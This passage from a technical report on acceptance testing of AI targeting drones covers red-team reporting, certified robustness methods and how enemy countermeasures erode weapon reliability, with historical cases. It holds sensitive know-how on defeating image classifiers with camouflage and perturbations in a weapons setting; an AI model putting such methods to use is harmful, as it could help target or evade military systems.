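The $100,000 paid for the last step of a search that others had already advanced a long way, so the 60 hours of AI work should not be equated with two years of expert review. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher also reached similar results later the same week. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that the attack extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics. Earlier failures had reduced the effort needed for the next attempt, which is the off-line learning that worried Littlewood and colleagues.

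The same can happen to a weapon. If new tools let attackers do in one day what used to take ten, the probability of resisting an attack of effort e changes from R(e) to R(10e). For drone A, the mean effort needed to defeat it falls from 50 days to five, and the chance that a ten-day attack succeeds rises from 18% to 86%.

Old figures for attacker effort can't all be reduced by the same factor, because the gains differ widely between targets. Anthropic's researchers also used the model against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model sped up the best attack on a simplified version, with seven of the ten rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800, but the full cipher remains unbroken. Its gains on some other algorithms were less than tenfold. Figures for camouflage may go out of date more slowly than those for mathematical attacks if each new pattern requires paint and a test flight,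 but an enemy with a copy of the drone's model can do much of the search for a pattern on a computer.

### What a red-team report must contain

A red-team result can count as acceptance evidence only if the buyer can tell which attackers it represents. The red-team report therefore needs at least six items, filled in below for an invented test of the drone.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker model | A tank crew that wants the drone to miss its vehicle. It uses materials an army can supply, and the tank must still be able to drive and shoot. |
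| Access | One captured drone with a readable copy of its model, but no training data. |
| Budget | Four specialists in attacks on image classifiers, 30 working days in autumn 2026, $60,000, 200 flights, and a list of the software and AI models used. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 30 days, or earlier if a method hides the tank in 15 of 20 flights. |
| All attempts | Eleven methods and 163 flights. One method met the target, eight failed, and the team dropped two after simulations. |
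| Independence | The army's test office chose and paid the team. The supplier answered questions but had no control over the methods or the report. |

The team has to define success before it starts. Otherwise its members may disagree about the results, as the students did about breaches, or lower the standard when their attacks go badly. The team should also check by hand any successes that software has counted. Nasr and colleagues did this because such software can make mistakes.

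The stopping rule affects the estimate of effort. Suppose that five teams attack a system. Three succeed, after 3, 8 and 20 days, and two stop without success, after 10 and 40 days. The successful teams took 10.3 days on average, but that figure ignores 50 days of fruitless work. If the chance of success per day is constant, the best estimate of the mean effort is the total effort divided by the number of successes:

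(3 + 8 + 20 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 27 days

This works only if the teams' reasons for stopping are unrelated to how close they were to success. If the two teams gave up because the system seemed hopelessly strong, the figure of 27 days may be too low. A deadline can also distort the result. Olovsson and colleagues initially set no end date because they feared that the students would change their behaviour as one approached.

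Missing attempts can turn a weak system into one with a spotless record. Suppose that a red team has a 50% chance of defeating a drone, and the supplier hires five teams separately. The chance that at least one finds nothing is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

A supplier that can choose which red-team report to submit will almost always have one that shows no failures. The buyer should therefore require suppliers to register every red-team test before it begins and to submit the results, whatever they are. The assurance case is the place to decide how much weight those results deserve relative to the random-sample test.

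An independent test can still involve the developer. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving outside attackers full details of the defence and having its designers try to break it too, since designers often know best where to look. But a developer who finds nothing has a good reason to stop looking early. SABER's contractors have the opposite incentive, because DARPA measures them by how much the red team improves. Buyers could create the same incentive in an acceptance test by paying the red team a bonus for each weakness it demonstrates.

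## Mathematical guarantees against worst-case inputs

A proof can rule out every attack of a defined kind, including those nobody has thought of, which a red team's failure to find an attack cannot do. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one input x, no change to x within a defined set alters the model's output. If the model also classifies x correctly, the worst-case failure W(x) is 0 for that set.

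The set is usually defined by a limit on changes to the picture's colour values, which run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. The limit may apply to each value separately, so that none changes by more than, say, 2/255, or to the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A certificate's radius is the largest total change it covers. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which the tester obtains a certificate.

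### Proofs about the network itself

An exact verifier determines whether a damaging change exists within the set. A conservative verifier either proves that none exists or returns an inconclusive result, which can happen even when the model is safe.

Take a toy network whose only input is a brightness between 0 and 1. Two neurons each pass the brightness on unchanged, and the network's score is the first neuron minus the second plus 0.6. A positive score means "military vehicle". The score is always 0.6, so the answer never changes. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron has to allow for a score as low as

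0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4

and declines. If it splits the brightness range in half and checks each half separately, the lowest possible score is 0.1 in both, and the proof is complete.

Verifiers for real networks use tighter bounds, but many also split hard cases into smaller ones until they settle them all or run out of time. A common type of neuron is either on or off, so 40 undecided neurons give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that exact verification is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every large network is very unlikely to exist.

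Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the search by building a network whose score cannot change by more than its input does. If a picture's score is 0.5 above the decision boundary, no change to the picture totalling less than 0.5 can alter the answer. The network must meet this limit for every input, which makes it harder to train to high accuracy.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that such a vote can guarantee if the tester knows only how often each label wins. Their procedure has four steps:

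1. Make 100 copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The label that the model gives most often is the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy receives this label. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% confidence.
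4. If p is above one half, certify the candidate label within the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise abstain.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound comes from the same formula as the zero-failure test:

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ

| Copies that agree, out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Radius | Radius if σ = 0.25 |
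|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ | 0.95 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.3σ | 0.57 |
| 80,000 | 0.796 | 0.83σ | 0.21 |
| 50,000 | below 0.5 | none, abstains | none |

Using more copies increases the radius very little. Cohen and colleagues round the best case to 4σ, but reaching the full 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and 5σ would take 24 million. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the picture harder to recognise.

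The proof rests on what happens to the vote when an enemy alters the picture. The change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The tester knows only that at least a share p of the original cloud gets the candidate label, and has to assume the worst about where the wrong answers lie. The worst arrangement is a flat boundary with all the wrong answers beyond it. If the enemy shifts the cloud by a distance r straight towards that boundary, the candidate's share of the vote falls to

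Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the radius in step 4.

The acceptance test samples random pictures, which an enemy can replace with others, so it could not give a worst-case guarantee. Randomized smoothing can, because it samples random noise that the tester's own software generates. The draws are therefore independent and come from exactly the intended distribution. The theorem then extends the result to every picture within the radius, including the most damaging one. For each picture, there is still a risk of at most 0.1% that the sampling was misleading and the certified radius is too large.

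The guarantee applies to the vote, so the drone has to take a vote in flight as well. Certifying one picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. A vote with only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. An enemy can also make the vote nearly a tie with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, so that the drone abstains and doesn't identify a tank.

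### Certified accuracy on standard pictures

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which researchers compare verification tools. The table combines figures from that report with those of Hu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200, and ImageNet has ordinary photographs in 1,000.

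| Method | Pictures | Allowed change | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Network verification, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Network verification, 2026 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 per value | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | total of 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
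| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | total of 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | total of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | total of 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | total of 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | total of 3 | 44% | 12% |

A total change of 1 can alter a single value by all 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Even against changes this small, every method in the table certifies fewer than half of the ImageNet pictures.

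A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255. For the first network, the verifier certified 66.0% of pictures and ran out of time on another 6.6%. For the second, wider network, the figures were 60.3% and 14.3%. The first network's true worst-case accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the second's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. Because these ranges overlap, a buyer who chose the first network for its higher certified accuracy might be choosing the weaker one.

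#### How large the networks can be

The networks in the competition's tasks have from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some tasks for the largest network allow changes to only a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers have just two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The task closest to the drone's uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on pictures 52 pixels wide. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still finds the object, so this task covers misses but not false alarms.

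LipNeXt reaches one to two billion parameters because its certificate comes from the network's design. Randomized smoothing works with any network that can classify noisy pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a system that removes the noise with a 552-million-parameter model and then classifies the picture with an 87-million-parameter one.

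Two recent papers address the main weaknesses of smoothing. Smoothing normally has to use one noise level for both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the level vary and reports gains in certified accuracy of 16% to 20% at radii from 0.5 to 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by using a locally linear approximation of the model, so a buyer should ask whether the certificate also allows for the error in that approximation.

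#### Errors in the proof

Verifiers can have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one. It also includes tasks with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report a property as proven. Developers built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months, with Claude Code doing most of the work. If capable verifiers become this quick to build, a buyer could check one supplier's proof with several independent tools.

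Rounding is harder to deal with. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this can change the outcome very close to a decision boundary. A drone's chip may round differently from the laboratory computer, particularly if the supplier has compressed the model to fit the chip.

### Certificates against patches

A patch certificate covers any change the enemy makes within one small area of the picture. This is closer to what a crew can do with a painted panel. Standard tests use square patches covering 1% to 3% of an ImageNet picture, as in *CertMask* (2025).

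One widely used defence is PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022. It masks parts of the picture, using a set of masks placed so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. With 36 masks, there are 36 ways to apply one and 630 ways to apply two, or 666 masked versions of each picture. The tester obtains a certificate if the model classifies all 666 versions of the clean picture correctly. When a real patch appears, the defence accepts the label that stays the same under every second mask. The correct label does, because once the first mask hides the patch, adding a second does not change the result. A wrong label caused by the patch does not, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the label changes.

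*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested such guarantees on traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. The original defence guaranteed correct answers on only 1.7% of pictures with one network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Against digital patches, the improved defence was right 80.9% and 85.7% of the time, but those patches had been designed for the undefended model. An attacker who adapted to the defence might do better, but with patches of this size could not push accuracy on the test pictures below the guaranteed 53.5% and 60.0%.

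Larger patches are harder to certify against. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), certified accuracy fell almost linearly with patch size. With patches 96 pixels wide, the method certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of ImageNet images. However, many of its certificates guarantee only that the right label stays among the model's first few choices. A guarantee about the first two choices is useless for a drone that chooses between two labels, because the right label is always one of them.

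An easier goal is to guarantee that the system either gives the right answer or raises an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its method can give this guarantee for almost all correctly classified pictures when the patch covers 2% to 2.4% of the picture. The guarantee is useful if an operator can check the picture when the alarm goes off. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, an enemy can stop the attack by using a patch to trigger the alarm.

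Masks also fail when camouflage covers most of the target. A traffic sign is still recognisable when a mask hides a sticker on it, but a mask large enough to hide a camouflage net also hides the tank. Training cannot fix this, because the masked picture no longer shows the tank.

A patch certificate may be undesirable for pictures without a military vehicle. If it allows any content in 2% of the picture, that content could be a real tank seen from far away, and the model would still have to report "no military vehicle".

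### Paint, nets and the wrong label

The pixel changes in most certificates are far smaller than anything a crew would do. Suppose a tank fills 5% of a colour picture 224 pixels wide, which is about 7,500 colour values, and new paint changes each value by 50 steps. The total change is

√7,500 × 50/255 ≈ 17

With σ = 1, the highest noise level in the table's smoothing results, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8. Sharper cameras do not close the gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise and so allow larger radii. But if the resolution doubles in each direction, the tank covers four times as many pixels, and the total change from its paint doubles.

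Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* why researchers keep the sets so small. People agree that a slightly altered picture still shows the same thing and should keep its label, but the full set of pictures that deserve the label "tank" has an irregular shape that nobody knows how to describe mathematically.

Some researchers certify robustness to physical changes instead. One set of tasks in the competition covers every picture that a camera could take if it moved about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than a drone moves between two frames. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) is part of an effort to extend smoothing to changes in a picture's content, but no published certificate covers a tank under a net.

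Proofs are more useful when a network has a few inputs with a clear meaning. The competition also includes networks that issue collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. A verifier can check whole ranges of encounters instead of only inputs close to one recorded example. The parts of a weapon that steer it or trigger an abort may therefore be better candidates for proof than its image classifier.

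An image certificate also covers only the picture the tester checked and its close neighbours. Goodfellow and Papernot note that nobody can list all the natural inputs a model will meet. Random sampling can partly fill this gap. If a model classifies 299 random pictures correctly and a verifier certifies every one, the zero-failure formula bounds the worst-case failure rate for the certified set at 1%, with 95% confidence. At today's certified accuracies, no image classifier in the table would come close to passing such a test.

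Finally, a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A model that never reports a military vehicle would receive a certificate with an unlimited radius for every picture. Testers in the laboratory know the correct labels and can leave out certificates for wrong answers, but nobody has those labels in flight. If the drone mistakes a tank under branches for a bush, a certificate computed on board may still guarantee that small pixel changes would not alter that answer.

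### Counting failures near an input

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed a middle way between average-case tests and proofs. Instead of asking whether any nearby change causes an error, they measure how common such changes are:

local failure rate = ∫ I(x′) · p(x′) dx′

This is the failure probability from the acceptance test, except that x′ is now an altered version of one picture and p describes the random changes. Probabilistic robustness is one minus this probability. Smoothing also uses random changes, but it uses them to certify a radius within which the vote stays the same.

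Advocates of random-sample testing object that a yes-or-no proof doesn't distinguish a model that fails on one input change in a billion from one that fails on half of them. They also argue that large networks are too hard to verify and that most users can accept a small risk. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that training a model to withstand every change is too conservative and reduces accuracy more than training it to withstand most changes.

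Failures may be extremely rare, which makes them hard to find in practice. Webb and colleagues used a method called multi-level splitting. It draws 10,000 random changes, keeps the 10% that come closest to causing a failure, makes new variations of those, and repeats the selection until failures appear. Each round reaches failures ten times rarer, so a one-in-a-trillion failure takes about 12 rounds.

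Multi-level splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Multi-level splitting found all of these failures, while ordinary random sampling missed eight, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical run took three seconds with multi-level splitting and three minutes with random sampling.

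The case for this measure is much weaker when an enemy is searching for the failure. Suppose a picture has 150,528 colour values, random changes have a total size of up to r, and the nearest error lies beyond a flat boundary at a distance of r/10. For the geometric reason given earlier, a random change has less than a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of crossing the boundary, so the measured robustness is effectively perfect. But an enemy who knows the direction can cross the boundary with only a tenth of the permitted change.

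Webb and colleagues acknowledge that with "an explicit and effective adversary" the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, likewise associates worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety. Zhao considers worst-case evaluation often unnecessary in benign environments, but a battlefield is not a benign environment.

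The measure still suits changes that nobody has optimised, such as dust on the lens, splashes of mud or branches thrown hastily over a turret. It can also rank models that all fail a strict proof, and *PRBench* (2025) provides a standard benchmark for this. But the tester has to choose the distribution of changes, and a poor choice can make a model look safer than it is. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a conservative estimate when the distribution is unknown. If the enemy can choose any distribution, however, it will put all the probability on a change that makes the model fail, so the most conservative estimate is again the worst case.

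## How countermeasures wear down demonstrated reliability

A weapon that passes an acceptance test can later become less reliable, even if the weapon itself doesn't change, because the enemy learns how to counter it. The enemy can use countermeasures more often and make them more effective. The record of an American artillery shell in Ukraine gives an idea of how fast this can happen.

### The Excalibur shell

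Excalibur is a 155-millimetre shell that uses GPS to steer itself to coordinates the gunners enter before firing. Ukrainian researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired near Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, a summary of a New York Times article, reports that confirmed hits peaked at 55% and were down to 7% in July 2023 and 6% in August. The Kyiv Post dates the peak to January 2023. Ukrainian crews largely gave up the shell, and the United States stopped supplying it.

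The evidence has several weaknesses. The research is confidential, and The New York Times saw only one of the two reports, according to the version of its article in The Japan Times. The Washington Post's account, reprinted in the Sun Journal, adds that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that observers did not see where many of them landed. Because the figures count only confirmed hits, the true rate in August may have been well above 6%. But if observers saw every hit in January and the true rate stayed at 55%, they must have missed 89% of the hits in August. Poor observation could easily have made a true rate of 12% look like 6%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 55%.

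The starting figure of 55% is uncertain too. At the worst point, one shell in 19 hit its target and each hit cost $1.9 million, or $100,000 per shell. In January, each hit cost $300,000, which at the same price per shell means that only one shell in three hit its target. The researchers may have counted shells differently for the two figures.

They blamed Russian jamming, which is plausible for a shell that depends on GPS. But guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and the reason is unclear. The Kyiv Post suggests that Ukrainian crews may have entered wrong target heights or skipped steps in preparing the shells. Such mistakes could lower the hit rate, but they would explain its decline only if they became much more common between January and August. Jamming probably caused most of the decline, though perhaps not all.

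### A simple model of the decline

The simplest model assumes that a weapon loses the same fraction of its remaining effectiveness every month:

p(t) = p₀ × exp(−kt)

Here p(t) is the success rate after t months, p₀ is the success rate at the start, and k is the rate of decline. (In the formula for the fielded failure rate, p stood for failures.) From January to August is seven months, so the Excalibur figures give

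k = ln(55/6) / 7 ≈ 0.32 per month

half-life = ln(2) / k ≈ 2.2 months

If the starting rate was one in three, as the cost figures imply, the half-life would be 2.8 months, so the doubt about January does not change the result much.

Suppose the manufacturer can fully restore the weapon's performance with an update every T months. The average success rate is then

p₀ × [1 − exp(−kT)] / (kT)

| Months between updates (T) | Average hit rate | Hit rate just before the next update |
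|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 40% |
| 3 | 36% | 21% |
| 6 | 25% | 8% |
| 12 | 14% | 1% |

Even with monthly updates, a shell that hit 55% of its targets in the acceptance test would average only 47% in the field.

#### Why the curve can mislead

The published figures cover only the beginning and end of the decline, so they fit a sudden drop in March as well as a smooth decline. A sudden drop would change the advice about updates. Suppose the enemy needs two months to counter each update, and the hit rate then falls at once from 55% to 6%. In that case, an army that updates every two months keeps its 55% hit rate, whereas the smooth curve predicts an average of 41%. With a sudden drop, the average is 39% if the army updates every three months and 22% if it updates every six. The army therefore benefits most from updating just before the enemy adapts, and an update that comes slightly too late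 loses much of its value.

Countermeasures also spread unevenly. According to Online.UA, Russia placed jammers around fixed targets such as headquarters. If shells hit 55% of unprotected targets and 2% of protected ones, an average hit rate of 6% would mean 92% of shots were fired at protected targets. The shell would then still work as well as before where there was no jammer. Michael Bohnert, an engineer at RAND, suggested that crews could vary the time and place of firing.

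The success rate eventually falls towards zero, but a countermeasure's drawbacks, such as the risks of running a powerful jammer, may keep the enemy from using it everywhere. The rate can also recover, as the JDAM bomb kit's did for a time after the kit received electronics that better resisted jamming.

### Radar against submarines, 1942 to 1943

Two well-recorded cycles from the Second World War show how irregular the decline can be. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, describe the first, the British air search for German submarines crossing the Bay of Biscay. Both had worked for the US Navy as operations researchers, scientists who studied how well military methods worked in practice. They measured the search by its sweep rate:

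sweep rate = (contacts / hours of search) × (area / number of submarines in it)

The sweep rate corrects for how long the aircraft searched and how many submarines there were to find, so a fall in the rate means the search itself has become less effective.

| Period | What changed | Sweep rate, square miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1942 | Aircraft with radar and searchlights began to attack at night | about 300 |
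| Late summer of 1942 | Submarines received sets that warned them of the radar | about a fifth of the earlier level |
| First half of 1943 | Aircraft received a radar that the warning sets could not detect | about 300 |
| Autumn of 1943 | Submarines stayed submerged as much as possible, and Germany worked on new warning sets | as low as a year earlier |

Even at its best, the search achieved only a tenth of the 3,000 square miles per hour that the aircraft's speed and range of vision implied, mainly because the submarines spent much of the day submerged.

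The sweep rate dropped abruptly in 1942 and then stayed low for months, so a step describes it much better than a smooth curve. The timing of each step depended partly on luck. The German air force captured one of the new radars in March 1943, but the German navy did not learn of this until September.

The cause of the second fall is less certain. In one chapter, Morse and Kimball link it to new warning sets that reached the submarines in autumn 1943, but in another they date the first effective sets to April 1944. If the later date is right, the orders to stay submerged must explain more of the fall.

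The Allies made things worse by overreacting. When several squadrons heard of the new warning sets, they switched off their radar altogether, which cut their aircraft's effectiveness to a half or a third. A later comparison of radar and visual sightings in the western Atlantic found that the sets had done little harm until the end of the war.

In another region, most patrols flew close to the coast, where there were few submarines. When planners moved some flights further out, the submarine crews there soon became more cautious, and sightings per flying hour fell. The rate was still about three times as high as near the coast, so the enemy's adaptation removed only part of the gain.

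### Torpedoes against noisemakers, 1943 to 1945

In September 1943, German submarines began to use a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. In its first battle, it hit at least three escort ships and sank two, according to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy study. The Allies had known of such a torpedo since early 1943 and had a countermeasure almost ready. They already set off mines with a device made of two steel bars that knocked together in the water. By the end of the year, escorts could tow a version of it about 200 yards behind them, and the torpedo would chase it because it was louder than the propellers.

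Morse and Kimball write that the torpedo hit no destroyer that towed its noisemaker according to instructions. The Navy study counts 51 probable hits by the end of the war in Europe, including seven on ships towing a noisemaker. Both accounts can be true, because two of those seven ships had noisemakers in poor condition and others may not have followed the instructions. Neither gives a failure rate for the torpedo, because the Allies rarely noticed one that missed.

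The noisemaker had costs of its own. It interfered with the ship's sonar, limited its manoeuvres and gave submarines early warning of its approach.

Its success also depended partly on luck. The Allies captured two of the torpedoes in June 1944, and the Navy studied 20 test runs that October. The noisemaker worked well, but mainly because the torpedo swung widely from side to side as it approached. Nobody had predicted this, and engineers explained it only after the war. Without the swinging, the study would have recommended towing the device 400 yards behind the ship for safety. A change to the torpedo's electronics might have removed the safety margin that the swinging provided, without the Allies knowing they had depended on it.

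### Trials that never stop

Morse and Kimball conclude that an army often cannot tell from a single encounter whether the enemy used a countermeasure or was lucky, and they recommend continuous field trials. Suppose an anti-ship missile has begun to miss, and engineers offer an anti-jamming device that sometimes breaks down. If 18 of 40 missiles hit without the device in a trial and 26 of 40 hit with it, the probability that the device helps is about 97%.

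By their rule, the navy should now fire ten missiles with the device for every one without it. If the evidence were weaker, the ratio would be two to one. The navy should drop the worse option completely only if the result holds for several months and intelligence suggests that it will last. Without continued comparison, nobody would notice if the enemy stopped jamming and the device became only a source of breakdowns.

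They also warn against combining data from before and after a change in enemy tactics. For example, a single hit rate for all 3,000 Excalibur shells would not describe their performance in either January or August. Separating the data leaves small samples, and they offer no general solution to this.

### How fast weapons change in Ukraine

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in 2024 that a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before it had to be reprogrammed or replaced. He thought a new weapon stayed at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared, the Kyiv Post reports. These are one expert's round numbers, but Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone project, described a similar pace. She said in September 2026 that technology at the front could change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War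 Is Changing Every Few Months*.

Guidance changes quickly too. Russia has enlarged the antenna arrays of its glide bombs several times. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in September that Russia was expected to fit 20-element arrays to its drones that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes how Ukraine has made its drones more autonomous to avoid Russian jamming.

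Russia's new jet-powered drones made Ukraine's air defence much less effective in 2026, and by early summer nearly half of them were getting through. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reports that Ukraine was stopping 77.4% a few months later. Most of this recovery may have come within two months, because in early October Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks*, still put the share getting through at nearly half. However, the 77.4% appears to come from a report on a single week, and weekly rates can vary a good deal.

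The choice of measure also matters. In July 2025, FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, told a US government commission that a growing share of Russia's Shahed drones was getting through. Yet in the largest attacks of that June and July, the strikes were sometimes only about 3% effective, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Their effectiveness improved in August, possibly because the drones had begun to attack in packs.

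### What is different about a model that learns

An army can often repair a classifier without changing the drone's hardware, by retraining the model on labelled pictures of the new camouflage and sending it out as a software update. Chapple reports that AI experts expect any vivid paint pattern to work only briefly, and the option of retraining is a good reason to believe them. Civilian trucks do not have bold black and white stripes, so a retrained model could learn to treat the stripes as a sign of a military vehicle, and the paint would then make the truck easier to find.

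Getting the pictures may be the slow part. When a drone's model misses a striped truck, it reports nothing, so nobody labels the picture unless someone watches the video live or reviews the recording later. The Allies had the same problem with torpedoes that missed.

Retraining against one trick does not protect the model against the next one, as the Go programs showed. It can also make the model worse at something it used to do well. Take these invented detection rates:

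| | Tanks without nets | Tanks under nets |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 30% |
| Model retrained on nets | 70% | 80% |

A test against nets gives the retrained model 80%, but an army that puts it on every drone should expect 70%, because the crews will take their nets off. Morse and Kimball analyse this kind of situation as a game in which each side should mix its options at random. Here the army should put the old model on one drone in seven. The detection rate is then 73% whatever the crews do:

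(1/7) × 90% + (6/7) × 70% = (1/7) × 30% + (6/7) × 80% ≈ 73%

The gain of three percentage points is small, and the calculation assumes that the army knows all four rates. But it shows why a test against this month's camouflage can overstate next month's performance, even if the model and the camouflage stay the same.

### Renewing an acceptance result

An acceptance result covers only the version tested, so a retrained model is a new item that needs evidence of its own.

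#### Regression tests

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to check that what used to work still works. If the buyer has kept the original test images secret from the developers, running a new model on them costs the buyer very little. The test set should also include every type of camouflage the army has met before, because an enemy can go back to an old one once the model no longer handles it.

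Frequent retraining gives bad models more chances to pass. If a supplier delivers a new version every month, each falls just short of the 99% standard, and each faces a fresh sample of 299 images, the chance that at least one of the twelve passes is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

To keep this risk below 5% for the whole year, the buyer can allow each test a risk of 0.05/12. Each version then needs

ln(0.05/12) / ln(0.99) ≈ 545.3

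or 546 correct answers. That is still affordable, but reusing the same images every month gradually weakens the test. A supplier who learns only whether each version passed can still keep the changes that help on those images, so the buyer has to replace some of them regularly.

Testing also takes time, during which the enemy may improve its countermeasures. In the Excalibur model with updates every three months, the average hit rate falls from 36% to 26% if the buyer tests each update for a month while countermeasures keep improving at the same rate. The real loss is probably smaller, because an enemy learns little about a version it has not yet met. But a slow, thorough test can still lose more hits than it saves, particularly if the old version is already failing. The buyer could run the regression test first, field the new version with a human operator checking its reports, and finish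 the longer tests while it is in use.

#### Monitoring in the field

Noticing a large drop in reliability takes far fewer trials than proving high reliability. If a type of shell has a true hit rate of 55%, 20 shots will produce six or fewer hits only about 2% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 20%, the chance of six or fewer hits is 91%. An artillery unit could therefore treat six or fewer hits in 20 shots as a warning that the hit rate has dropped.

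Smaller changes take more data to detect. If the drone's model normally misses 1% of vehicles, a reasonable alarm would go off at four or more misses among 100 vehicles, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If the miss rate rose to 5%, that alarm would go off only 74% of the time.

Both alarms depend on someone knowing the correct answers. For the drone, analysts could watch a random sample of recorded video and count the vehicles the model missed. The sample will make the model look too reliable if jamming cuts the video link, because the recordings then leave out the hardest flights. The sweep rate offers a partial check. If the drones report fewer vehicles per flying hour while intelligence still indicates the same number in the area, the enemy may have found a way to hide them.

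#### Expiry dates

A buyer can also give each acceptance result an expiry date. If the success rate declines smoothly and the buyer needs at least p_min, the result remains good for

t = ln(p₀ / p_min) / k

For a shell that starts at 55% and has to stay above 40%, with Excalibur's rate of decline, that is one month.

A fixed expiry date for a test result works less well when countermeasures arrive in steps. If new ones appear at random, on average every three months, there is a 10% chance of one within ten days, and armies cannot repeat a full acceptance test that often. It is more practical to let a result expire when the supplier changes the model, the monitoring raises an alarm, or intelligence reports a new countermeasure. A calendar date can serve as a backstop. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2024 (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that they expected the weapons then working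 well to become much less effective within a year, so a backstop of one year is probably too long for a weapon in heavy use.

The age of a reliability test result should be measured from the weapon's first use against an enemy rather than from its delivery. Western guided weapons usually worked well when they first reached Ukraine and declined as Russian forces adapted. An enemy can learn much less from a weapon in storage, unless it obtains a copy. The weapon's test result may therefore look sound for years and then lose half its value within two months of the first battle.

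## Assurance arguments that combine statistical and adversarial evidence

A tested drone comes with several results that measure different things, such as 299 correct answers on natural images, a red-team report and perhaps some robustness certificates. In the assurance case, the buyer sets out how these results together support a single decision.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

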